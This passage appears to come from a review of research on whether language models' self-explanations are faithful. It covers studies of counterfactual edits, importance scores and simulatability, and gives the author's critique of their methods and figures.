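| SHAP on a loan application (AlMarri and colleagues) | about 440 |
| Kernel SHAP on the same application (their estimate) | about 2,205 |

AlMarri and colleagues ran each model 440 times per loan. They sampled four orders of the 21 features. Each order took 22 steps, and at each step they ran the model with five different sets of replacement values (4 × 22 × 5 = 440). Explaining 250 loans at that rate takes 110,000 runs per model.

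Teofili and colleagues propose a compromise called ELLMER, which uses the models' own explanations to decide where an algorithm should look:

1. Ask for importance scores with all three prompts, and take the top features from each reply. For whole fields this means the top half, and for words the top five.
2. Keep the features that appear most often across the three lists.
3. If their scores add up to less than 0.5, add more features until they reach that threshold.
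4. Run Certa, Lemon or Minun on the remaining features only.

Shortening the list from eight fields to four reduces the number of combinations that an exhaustive algorithm has to test from 255 to 15.

ELLMER's explanations were nearly as good as those of the full algorithms. With Certa, the average deletion score for whole fields was 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for Certa alone. Every counterfactual was still valid. With Minun, validity was about two percentage points lower than for Minun alone.

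It is less clear how much ELLMER saves, because Teofili and colleagues give two different ranges. In their abstract, they report a saving of up to tenfold, but in their results, they report that ELLMER needs 10 to 100 times fewer tokens than a full search. The published version keeps both statements, and only a tenfold saving is consistent with both.

ELLMER's success suggests that self-explanations contain useful information even when their exact scores are unreliable. The evidence is stronger for words than for fields, because a shortlist of three fields out of six might include the decisive one by luck, while a list that starts with five words out of dozens or hundreds probably wouldn't. Teofili and colleagues don't report a comparison with random shortlists or with shortlists of the fields where the two records differ, so it is unclear how much the model's own explanation contributes.

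### Why the tie and the gap can both be right

The 2023 study found no difference between ChatGPT's explanations and LIME's, but this does not show that ChatGPT's were as good, and the researchers themselves distrusted the tests they used. With 100 reviews and confidence figures that barely changed, the study could have missed even a fairly large difference in quality. By comparison, Teofili and colleagues used ten data sets, each with between 91 and 2,293 test pairs, and deleted up to 90% of the features.

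Film reviews are also an easy subject for self-explanation. Words such as "superbly" are important both to readers and to most models, so a model that names the obvious words will usually be right. Brandl and Eberle's annotators did as well as the algorithm, probably for the same reason. General knowledge about which fields matter helps less with record matching. Whether two records match depends on how their fields compare, and a model may rely on a product code in one pair and on the price in the next.

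The computed methods also differed. LIME's explanations of ChatGPT were based on only about ten altered reviews per word and the same coarse confidence figures that weakened the tests. Certa was designed for record matching and measures importance by whether the answer reverses, which is close to what the tests score. That gives Certa an advantage, but its design can't account for the whole gap, because Lemon, a relative of LIME, also beat the self-explanations by a wide margin.

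The 2026 comparison has a weakness that Huang and colleagues avoided by computing LIME's scores under the same prompt as the self-explanation. Teofili and colleagues report one result per model for each algorithm, but three for the self-explanations, one for each prompt. Some self-explanations may therefore have been compared with explanations of the model under a different prompt. This could have changed the size of the gap, but it seems unlikely to have produced such a large and consistent difference.

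No study has yet tested the same model on both tasks with the same competing methods and measures, so it is hard to separate the effect of the task from the effects of these choices. The use of newer models is a poor explanation for the gap, because it would mean that models have become worse at explaining themselves while improving at nearly everything else.

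## Can a model name the change that would alter its answer?

In the record-matching study by Teofili and colleagues, 71% to 83% of the models' own counterfactuals changed the answer. Other studies have found rates from 0% to 100%. The rate depends on the model and the task, and it falls sharply when the prompt asks for the smallest change that would work.

### The first tests

Madsen and colleagues ran the first such tests in 2024 on five open models that are now outdated: Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. They asked each model for a counterfactual, a list of important words and a redacted text. The four datasets contained film reviews, short artificial stories with a question about where someone is, other stories with multiple-choice questions, and pairs of texts in which one may imply the other.

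No kind of explanation was reliable on every task. Llama 2 70B's counterfactuals worked only on the film reviews, and its word lists worked only on the artificial stories and the pairs of texts. The best kind also depended on the model. For film reviews, counterfactuals were best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. Falcon's counterfactuals did badly on every task. Larger models generally did better, but the small Mistral model was far better than any other, including Llama 2 70B, at listing the words that mattered in a review.

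Asking Llama 2 70B what "you" would answer, rather than what "a human" would answer, made little difference. Madsen and colleagues had thought the "you" wording might help if the model had some knowledge of its own behaviour. A model that answered both questions from general knowledge about reviews would produce the same result, but the result doesn't rule out self-knowledge.

A counterfactual can pass the faithfulness test while revealing little about the model's original answer, as one published example shows. A reviewer called a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly "awful" and "the worst film I have seen in a long time", and complained that it seemed to be set in America and that Kelly had an Irish accent. Told to reverse the sentiment with as few edits as possible, Llama 2 70B changed "awful" to "fantastic" and "worst" to "best", which would probably have been enough. But it also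 made the story an American one that seemed to be set in Australia, and made Kelly an Irishman with an Australian accent. With a slightly different prompt, it discarded the review and wrote a longer one recommending the film. Both edits counted as faithful because the model labelled them positive, but neither shows whether "awful" had decided the original answer.

### Quoted phrases and repeated attempts

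*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) compared counterfactuals with phrases that models quoted as their reasons. Three models with two to eight billion parameters classified 200 food recall notices by type of hazard and 200 film review excerpts by sentiment. One review hinted that a film could be a blast, then added "Alas, these are only hints". Llama 3 8B labelled it negative and quoted that sentence as its reason. Its counterfactual replaced the sentence with "And indeed, these are more than just hints", so here both explanations concerned the same sentence.

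Randl and colleagues tested explanations by masking a fifth of the text at a time, starting with the parts the explanation had picked out, and recording when the model's label changed. They also compared the explanations with scores computed from gradients and attention weights. The models' explanations could agree well with human judgement, but they did not fully reflect how the models reached their decisions. The researchers called counterfactuals a promising alternative to SHAP and LIME, provided that users adapt the prompt to the task and check each counterfactual.

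Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) were more cautious in the extended study, *Mind the Gap*. They tested models with one to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, and stressed that a model's counterfactual may not change its answer. They described the quoted phrases as the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data. For counterfactuals, they proposed having the model write several different ones, running it on each, and keeping those that change its answer. On average, this was 16 times faster than SHAP.

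They also give a formula for estimating how many attempts a user needs. In the simplest case, where each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.4, six attempts give a 95% chance of success. If p is 0.1, reaching 95% takes 29. On some inputs p may be close to zero, where more attempts would hardly help.

This remedy suits users who just want a counterfactual that works. Its success is weaker evidence that models understand their own behaviour, because the working edit is found by testing, as in search algorithms such as MiCE. A model that wrote varied edits at random would also succeed eventually.

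### Seven models and six tasks

A model's success at one task is a poor predictor of its success at another. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six tasks. It checked each counterfactual twice, once in a new session and once with the earlier conversation still in context. The table gives the range of validity across the models when the prompt simply asked for a counterfactual.

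| Task | New session | Conversation left in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes-or-no decisions about people, such as loans | 33–90% | 9–90% |
| Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 6–100% | 19–100% |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 65–88% | 35–100% |
| Sentiment of sentences from film reviews | 42–99% | 32–100% |
| How one sentence relates to another | 23–91% | 29–98% |
| School mathematics problems | 0–13% | 17–86% |

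The income row leaves out Gemma 2 9B, which almost never produced a counterfactual for that task.

In one of the mathematics problems, Ken puts two pounds of jelly beans in a box and adds enough brownies to triple the weight. He then adds two more pounds of jelly beans and enough gummy worms to double the weight again. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the first two pounds to three. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but in a new session the model answered 26. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have given 25.

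The mathematics results probably understate how well models can explain themselves. The edited problem had to produce one exact number, whereas a film review only has to change from negative to positive. The models also had to answer without writing out their working. In Ken's case, the model made one mistake revising the problem and another solving it, and neither is much evidence of whether it knew why it had answered 16.

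Leaving the conversation in place changed validity greatly, in both directions. For Mistral Small 24B on the mathematics problems, validity rose from 0% to 86%. The model had just read which number the user wanted and may have repeated it. For Llama 3.1 8B on decisions about people, validity fell from 33% to 9%, perhaps because the model stuck to its first answer. A user who checks a counterfactual by asking "and what would you say now?" in the same chat therefore learns little about how the model would treat a new applicant.

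Dehghanighobadi and colleagues compared larger and smaller models from the same family. The larger model produced valid counterfactuals more often in 12 of the 18 comparisons in their table, the smaller one did in five, and one was a tie. They write that smaller models tended to do better, which these results don't support.

They also tried a two-step prompt, in which the model first named the parts of the input behind its answer and then changed only those parts. The results were mixed. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, validity on decisions about people fell from 90% to 47%. The most striking improvement was for Mistral Small on mathematics, where validity rose from 0% to over 70%, but this may be an error in the table. Leaving the conversation in place appears to cut Mistral Small's validity on mathematics to 1%, although it raised validity for each of the other six models, so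 someone may have swapped the two figures.

### Asking for the smallest edit

None of these studies could determine whether a valid edit was larger than necessary. Mayne and colleagues could, because they used records with only a few fields and ran each model on every record (see the section on testing).

They tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The first task was to decide from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The second was to decide whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its floor area and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The third was to predict heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. The models' answers didn't need to be correct, because the counterfactuals only had to describe the models' own behaviour.

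The researchers used two prompts. In the first, they asked the model to revise the record so that its answer would change. In the second, they asked for the smallest such revision, which would put the new record just across the model's "internal decision boundary", and explained how to calculate the distance between records. The table gives averages over the seven models. An exact hit is a valid counterfactual at the smallest possible distance from the original record.

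| Task | Valid: any edit | Valid: smallest edit | Exact hits: any edit | Exact hits: smallest edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 97.1% | 36.3% | 8.5% | 18.1% |
| House prices | 95.6% | 19.6% | 0.04% | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | 97.9% | 27.1% | 0.1% | 14.4% |

Across the three tasks, exact hits averaged 2.9% with the first prompt and 14.9% with the second. No model scored above 32% on any task.

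When there was no limit on how much models could change, they nearly always changed far more than necessary. The average excess distance was 0.13 for income and 0.36 for the other two tasks, on a scale where 1 is the distance between the two most different records. When o3 had to make a house cost more than $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That edit is almost certain to work, but it doesn't indicate the smallest change that would alter the model's answer.

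With the second prompt, the average excess distance of the valid edits fell to between 0.02 and 0.03, but most edits no longer changed the answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest validity on the income task, at 67%, but fell to 18% on house prices, where o3 was highest at 40%.

Two answers from DeepSeek-R1 70B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, illustrate the two kinds of error. In the first, the model had put a house with 8,000 square feet, one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors above $1.5 million. The prompt asked for any edit that would bring it below. The model considered 500 square feet, decided that this might be too extreme, and settled on 2,000 square feet with two bathrooms and two floors. By Gower's distance, the measure from the section on testing, the two houses are this far apart:

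(6,000/9,500 + 0/4 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 4 = 0.41

Even if this edit works, the user can't tell whether changing the area, the bathrooms or the floors altered the answer, or how much of each change was necessary.

In the second case, the house had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and three floors, and the model was asked for the smallest edit. It compared the possible one-step changes and correctly found that cutting the area to 9,500 square feet was the smallest, at a distance of 0.013. (It didn't divide by four, but this didn't affect the order.) It then reasoned that the change "might be enough to tip the price below the threshold". Mayne and colleagues don't report how the model priced the smaller house, but it would be surprising if a 5% cut in floor area had brought the price of such a large house below the threshold.

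### One gap in knowledge, two kinds of error

We should expect both errors from a model that can only roughly estimate where its answer changes. The lender's model refused the applicant in the earlier sections but would have approved them at an income of £45,000. Suppose the model can only place that threshold between £35,000 and £60,000, with every value equally likely. The income it names then determines which error it risks.

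| Income named | Chance that it is enough | Average overshoot when it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £60,000 | 100% | £12,500 |
| £50,000 | 60% | £7,500 |
| £40,000 | 20% | £2,500 |

Asking for a small change moves the model down the table but adds no information about the threshold. A model that had this information could give £45,000 and avoid both errors. The trade-off between validity and minimality is therefore a sign that the information is missing. A better prompt can change which error the model makes, but it can't remove the errors.

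The exact hits are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they look. With the second prompt, slightly more than half of the valid edits were exact hits, but a model that always made the smallest possible change would also score an exact hit whenever a record lay right next to the boundary, and would fail on nearly all the others. Mayne and colleagues give the same explanation for why the valid edits were so small. Comparing the models with a fixed rule, such as "change the area by one step", would have shown whether they knew anything beyond making a small change.

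The researchers checked several other explanations for the failures, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B. They used o3 to write 20 versions of each prompt, and none produced counterfactuals that were both valid and minimal. They also replaced their distance measure with three others, including one based on similarity of meaning. With each, validity on house prices was 100% when the model could make any edit and 12% to 13% when it was told to make the smallest one. Adding random variation to the models' output made little difference to the averages. Unstable answers also could not account for most of the failures on the income task, as explained in the section on testing.

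Another possibility was that the models couldn't calculate distances. To test this, the researchers gave them a house and four alternatives, and asked which alternative was closest. The three models that reason in writing chose correctly at least 98% of the time, compared with 58% to 72% for the others. o3 made no mistakes, so it could compare candidate edits. Yet when asked for the smallest edit to a house that would change its answer, it found that edit only 24% of the time.

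Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning about houses and found no explicit attempt to predict its own answer to the edited record. The model relied on general observations, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price. They then used a longer prompt instructing it to propose at least five edits, predict its own answer to each, and choose the smallest that would work. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the average excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. The model followed the steps, but many of its predictions of its own answers appeared to be wrong.

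These tasks were very simple, and Mayne and colleagues expect models to do worse on records with more fields. However, the result may not carry over to ordinary text, because the records test whether a model can locate a numerical threshold precisely, and a film review has no close equivalent to such a threshold.

If a model names a larger change than necessary, someone who needs a precise answer can use that change as a starting point. If a house with 10,000 square feet is above the threshold and one with 2,000 is below it, the user can submit the midpoint and keep halving the gap. With areas in steps of 500 square feet, four runs are enough to find where the answer changes, as long as it changes only once between those two sizes.

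### Do larger models do better?

Scale seems to matter much more for text. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models classified film reviews and decided whether a statement followed from a paragraph, then wrote minimal edits meant to reverse their answers. The table shows how often the edits succeeded with the basic prompt.

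| Model | Film reviews | Does the statement follow? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 94% |

Across all the results, validity rose by about 12 percentage points on average with each doubling of model size. For Llama on film reviews, however, the gains levelled off, with most of the improvement coming before eight billion parameters. Larger models also more often edited words that human annotators had marked as evidence. For Qwen on film reviews, the share of such edits rose from 30% in the smallest model to 59% in the largest.

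Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success. The two findings are compatible because all of their models had at least 27 billion parameters, and models above that size differed fairly little in the newer study by Kalyvas and colleagues. The tests also have different requirements. If a model replaces "dull" with "engaging", the review moves well past the point where the label changes, and the newer study doesn't measure how far past. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, and they note that this doesn't show that an edit was the smallest possible. Their results suggest that larger models are better at writing text that gets a particular label, but don't establish whether those models can also identify where their own answers change.

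In the basic prompt, the researchers also never told the model that it was explaining itself. They wrote that a paragraph "was classified as" negative and asked for changes that would make "the classifier" choose positive. A good writer who knew nothing about the classifier could often make such changes. In a second version, the model wrote the edit in the same conversation as its answer, and the researchers still checked the edit separately. Average validity over the 20 combinations of model and task rose only from 62% to 65%.

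A third version asked the model to list the words behind its answer and then change only words from that list. It produced the edits closest to the original in 15 of the 20 combinations, and the edits that best matched the annotators' evidence also in 15. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this prompt makes explanations look better while making them less faithful. The first claim is well supported, but the second holds mainly in comparison with the same-conversation prompt. Compared with the basic prompt, listing the words first raised validity in 11 combinations, lowered it in nine, and raised the average by one percentage point. The clearest losses were among the three largest Qwen models, where validity fell on both tasks. For Qwen 72B on film reviews, it fell from 94% to 83%. So the prompt may well reduce faithfulness in some capable models, but explanations that looked better weren't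 generally less faithful.

The age of the models limits what all these studies can show about current systems. The newest models Mayne and colleagues tested date from the first half of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several stronger ones. Kalyvas and colleagues published in September 2026 but used model families from 2024. Teofili and colleagues tested more recent models but didn't measure how large the edits were.

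### Contrasts in prose

A model can also answer "why this rather than that?" in an ordinary sentence, without editing anything. In *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, Paranjape and co-workers (2021) had language models complete sentences that contrasted two possible answers, for example by stating that peanuts are usually salty while raisins are sweet. Models given these sentences before choosing an answer did better on two commonsense tests than models given non-contrastive explanations. People also judged the contrastive sentences more relevant to the question.

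Those results concern usefulness and plausibility. Because the sentence came before the answer, a tester can also check whether it influenced the answer by swapping its two halves, so that peanuts are sweet and raisins are salty. If the answer doesn't change, the model probably wasn't relying on the sentence. This test doesn't work for an explanation the model writes after answering, which is what users usually get.

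Researchers test contrastive explanations in prose less often than edits, because the prose doesn't include a new input to run. Suppose a model's explanation is that it put a house above $1.5 million "rather than below because it is so large". A tester has to decide how much smaller to make the house. If 7,000 square feet doesn't change the answer, the explanation may be false, or the change may have been too small. A tester can check an edited record in one run because it specifies the size. Madsen and colleagues studied only explanations that they could check by running the model again, and they see no reason to trust free prose more than the kinds that failed. Their caution is reasonable, but a vague explanation can be right about the direction of an effect even when a precise edit is wrong about its size. For example, "because it is so large" could be true even if the model's edit wrongly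 puts the point where its answer changes at 9,500 square feet.

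## Which explanations help someone predict what the model will do?

Importance scores, counterfactuals and free-text explanations usually need different tests, but an observer can use any of them to predict the model's answer to another input. The simulatability gain, described in the section on testing, therefore measures all three on the same scale.

To predict what a model will do, people need more than a faithful explanation of one answer. Suppose a model reads a passage about steam engines and answers that Arthur Woolf patented an engine in 1805. A feature-importance method may correctly identify the sentence that led to this answer, but knowing that sentence may not help anyone predict how the model will answer a question about coal.

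Hase and Bansal (2020) ran early tests of whether explanations from LIME and other methods help people predict a model's answers. According to Hong and Roth, they distinguished two tasks. In forward simulation, the observer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's answer to that input. In counterfactual simulation, the observer also sees the model's answer and predicts its answer to a changed input. Researchers call the changed input a counterfactual even if the model's answer stays the same, so "follow-up question" is a clearer name.

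Chen and co-workers (2023) applied the second task to explanations that language models write. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), they found that models did not explain themselves consistently once the question changed. Mayne and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the design. First, Chen and co-workers measured observers' accuracy only when they had the explanation, so correct predictions that they could have made without it counted in the explanation's favour. Second, some follow-up questions also tested the model's other knowledge. In one, a model reasons that a hummingbird (2 grams) is heavier than a pea (1 gram), and the observer must predict whether it will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The answer depends on the model's belief about the bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't mention.

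### Reasoning, sentences and single words

In June 2026, Hong and Roth compared computed explanations with self-explanations on this test. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. Some questions in SQuAD 2.0 can't be answered from their passage. Three small models answered both questions in each pair. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's second answer from the two questions and the first answer, once with an explanation of the first answer and once without.

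The computed explanations came from MExGen. Hong and Roth inserted its top-scored sentence or word into fixed wording, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The self-explanations were either step-by-step reasoning the model wrote before answering or a short justification it wrote afterwards. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

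| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top-scored sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top-scored sentence and its top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Top-scored word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

These are net gains. Llama's reasoning corrected 332 of the 1,204 predictions and spoiled 43.

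The figures seem to favour computed sentences over justifications, and reasoning over both, but the predictor may not have had the passage. Hong and Roth say the predictor is given the passage, yet the prompts they print contain only the questions, the first answer and the explanation. If those prompts are complete, an explanation that quotes the passage gives the predictor text it needs to answer the follow-up question at all, and the gain would partly measure reading comprehension.

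The control with random sentences fits this reading. A random sentence from the passage raised exact matches for Llama by 4.5 points, more than Llama's own justification did. The sentence MExGen scored highest did much better than a random one, so the scoring mattered. But a sentence that answers one question about a passage may well contain the answer to another, particularly because SQuAD's unanswerable questions were written to resemble answerable ones.

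One published success shows how this could work. The follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and without an explanation GPT-5 mini predicted that the model would answer 1890. According to the model's reasoning, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which dates from 1263. Given that reasoning, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable. Anyone could conclude from the reasoning that the question is unanswerable, without learning anything about the model.

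In the third row of the table, adding the top word to the top-scored sentence roughly halved the gain for Llama, even though the explanation still contained the whole sentence. For the Woolf question, the added word was "Arthur", which perhaps drew the predictor's attention back to the first answer. The smaller gain can't be due to missing information, so the wording of an explanation must affect its score.

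Hong and Roth repeated the Llama tests with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor. The gain from reasoning fell from 24.0 to 17.9 points, and the gain from the top-scored sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9. Adding the top word no longer made a difference. Reasoning therefore helped most with either predictor, but the large gain from the top-scored sentence depended on the predictor.

They also trained a smaller model to imitate the three models' answers, with or without their explanations as extra training material. The smaller model could read the passage when it answered the follow-up questions. Training on top-scored sentences changed its exact matches by between −1.0 and +0.2 points, while training on reasoning added 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. This isn't decisive, because learning from explanations is a different task from reading them, but it is what we would expect if the sentences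 had helped GPT-5 mini mainly by giving it text from a passage it couldn't see.

### Information about the task or about the model

An explanation can contain two kinds of useful information. Task information, such as the fact that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, helps predict what any competent model will do. Model information describes what this particular model does, such as accepting any date in the passage as an answer. A developer looking for faults needs model information, because correct answers are fairly predictable without it.

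Hong and Roth separated the two by giving GPT-5 mini one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answer. The table lists the percentage-point gains in exact matches.

| Model to predict | With Llama's reasoning | With Mistral's reasoning | With Qwen's reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 24.0 | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Mistral | 16.3 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
| Qwen | 20.1 | 21.8 | 22.3 |

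A model's own reasoning always helped the most, but sometimes by less than a point. Averaged over the three models, it added 21.5 points, while reasoning from another model added 19.6, or about nine tenths as much. Hong and Roth likewise conclude that the gain comes mostly from information about the task and less from information about the model.

Part of the remaining tenth may reflect a model's phrasing rather than useful model information. Models phrase answers differently, and an exact match requires the same words, so a predictor could gain a little just by copying a model's style. Other gains would count as useful model information. For example, if Llama misreads the passage in its reasoning, it may misread it the same way for the follow-up question, and its reasoning would then predict its mistake better than Qwen's would.

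### Eighteen models and small changes to a record

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues avoided the problem of the missing passage by using questions that contain all the relevant facts. Six of their seven data sets describe people, such as heart patients, employees and bank customers, and the seventh contains moral dilemmas about a vehicle that must hit one of two groups. Each model answered yes or no, or chose which group to hit, and explained its answer. For the six data sets about people, the follow-up question described another person from the same data whose record differed in one or two fields. This kept the changes realistic and small enough for the explanation to be relevant.

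Five language models predicted the answers of 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Four of the five were also among the 18. Depending on the model being predicted, average accuracy ranged from 64% to 75% without explanations and from 70% to 82% with them. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible improvement.

Explanations from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, produced the largest normalised gain. They raised predictors' accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%, closing about 36% of the gap to perfect accuracy. The normalised gain was 34.7% for GPT-5.2 and 28.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Very small models generally did worse, but beyond a modest size, more capable models didn't give more helpful explanations.

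The gain also depends on the predictor. The three weaker predictors gained 11 to 12 points and the two stronger ones about five. The weaker predictors also achieved a larger share of the possible improvement, about a third compared with just under a quarter for the stronger ones.

Some of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes. When a model's answer stayed the same, the predictors wrongly expected it to change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation, and in 12% to 20% with one. A general warning that small changes to the input often don't change the answer might also have prevented some of those errors.

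Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help as much as the model's own. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and compared the normalised gains.

| Family of the model to predict | Own explanation | Another family's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
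| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were significantly better than borrowed ones in every family, in the statistical sense. But the borrowed explanations still had 88% to 95% as much predictive value, close to the nine tenths in Hong and Roth's transfer test, although the tasks, models and predictors were different. Both experiments suggest that self-explanations contain some information about the particular model, but that most of their predictive value comes from elsewhere.

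One example illustrates the small difference. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave a company. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time there, while Claude's listed a low salary, an entry-level job, age and education. In the follow-up record, the employee had more education and had stayed longer, and the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right when they read the explanation from the model whose answer they were predicting, and wrong when they read the other model's.

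Explanations can mislead in individual cases even when they improve predictions on average. GPT-5.2 was given a scenario in which continuing straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to continue straight, explaining that when the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although a reader who trusted the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

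Explanations of these moral choices improved predictions by only 6.0% of the possible amount on average, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse, with a score of −30.4%. Across all the data, all five predictors were wrong when given between 6% and 15% of each model's explanations. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading", but their definition can include cases where the predictors would have been wrong anyway, so the explanations may not have caused all of the errors.

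### People gained more confidence than accuracy

Both studies used language models as observers, although most explanations are meant for people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 university students predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. The students saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

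The explanations raised the students' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could be due to chance. The students' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Yin and Neubig's students gained only two to four points from importance scores, although they were predicting the same output that the scores explained.

The students' comments suggest when an explanation helps. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils. A student inferred that few pupils are guaranteed lunch and used this to predict the next answer. Another explanation compared mail carriers' work with more dangerous jobs, and a student concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail leading someone to abandon a correct prediction.

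Language models appeared to benefit far more on the same kind of question. Average gains were about 30 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the predictor and 15 with GPT-4.1. But unlike the students, these predictors could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted declining as an error. In one typical setting, GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed 57% of the time without an explanation and 91% of the time with one. When it did guess, its accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%. Its overall accuracy rose by 33 points, but it would have risen by about 29 if the model had guessed more often at its original accuracy.

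The language model and the students also made the same prediction only about 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers, so an automated predictor is a doubtful substitute for a person. But the human study is small and GPT-4 is an old model, so we can't tell from these results how much people would gain from current models' explanations.

The value of step-by-step reasoning also varies between studies. In this study, justifications written after the answer helped each predictor slightly more than reasoning did, by about one point. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen 3 models wrote for users were more helpful than their raw reasoning, which was over five times as long. The large advantage of reasoning in the June study is therefore an exception, and may come from its use of passages that the predictor apparently couldn't read.

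### Predictors that bypass the explanation

Poché and colleagues raised a broader objection to automated predictors in September 2026: a language model asked to predict another model's answers can do the task itself instead. They had language models predict the labels that classifiers gave to texts such as film reviews, news articles and short biographies. The predictors saw 20 texts and the classifier's labels, with or without explanations, and then predicted its labels for 20 new ones.

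The researchers chose the texts so that half of the classifier's labels were wrong. A predictor that always gave the correct label would therefore agree with the classifier 50% of the time. On several data sets, predictors that had seen only the class names, with no examples or explanations, agreed more than 70% of the time. They must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, perhaps because the same ambiguous texts misled both. LIME scores and descriptions of themes inside the classifier increased agreement only slightly.

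The predictor could score as well with a poor explanation as with a good one. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated the dentist class with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as a theme that counted against that class. The predictor's average score was 71.2% with either method.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" keeps the predictor from using its general knowledge, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing which class each label stands for. Poché and colleagues tested a sham explanation that did only this. It contained no information about how the classifier reached its decisions, yet it beat every real method of the same type.

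These two problems affect the earlier results in opposite ways. A predictor that ignores explanations makes the same predictions with and without them, so bypassing pushes the gain towards zero. Bypassing can't explain the positive gains that Mayne and colleagues found, but it may have made them too low, and it could explain why their stronger predictors gained less. An explanation that leaks missing information raises the gain. This is a more serious worry for Hong and Roth's June study, where quoting the passage could help the predictor in much the same way as revealing the hidden labels did.

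Leaks are less of a problem with Mayne and colleagues' records, because the predictor sees every field and knows what the answers mean. It can still learn how to do the task from an explanation, for example that chest pain during exercise suggests heart disease. Comparing a model's own explanations with borrowed ones is the best protection against this, since the predictor can learn the task from either. The differences of two to four percentage points in that comparison are therefore stronger evidence than the full gains of up to 36.5% that a model's explanations contain information about that model.

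The objection has limits. Poché and colleagues used predictors with at most 15 billion parameters, which did not reason in writing, and tasks that the predictors had probably seen in training. Their explanations also covered texts other than the one being predicted, whereas Mayne and colleagues explained a record nearly identical to the one in the follow-up question. Explanations made the clearest difference where the task was hard, such as telling anger from annoyance. Poché and colleagues recommend using unfamiliar or difficult tasks and including more of the model's mistakes, because a predictor that solves the task correctly will fail to predict the model's wrong answers.

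### Importance scores rewritten as prose

Many users find a chart of importance scores hard to read, and a language model can turn the scores into a sentence. Hong and Roth tested this in June by giving GPT-4o mini the sentence and word that MExGen had scored highest. They told it to write one fluent sentence and add no facts. The resulting explanation reads like a self-explanation, but its content comes from MExGen's scores.

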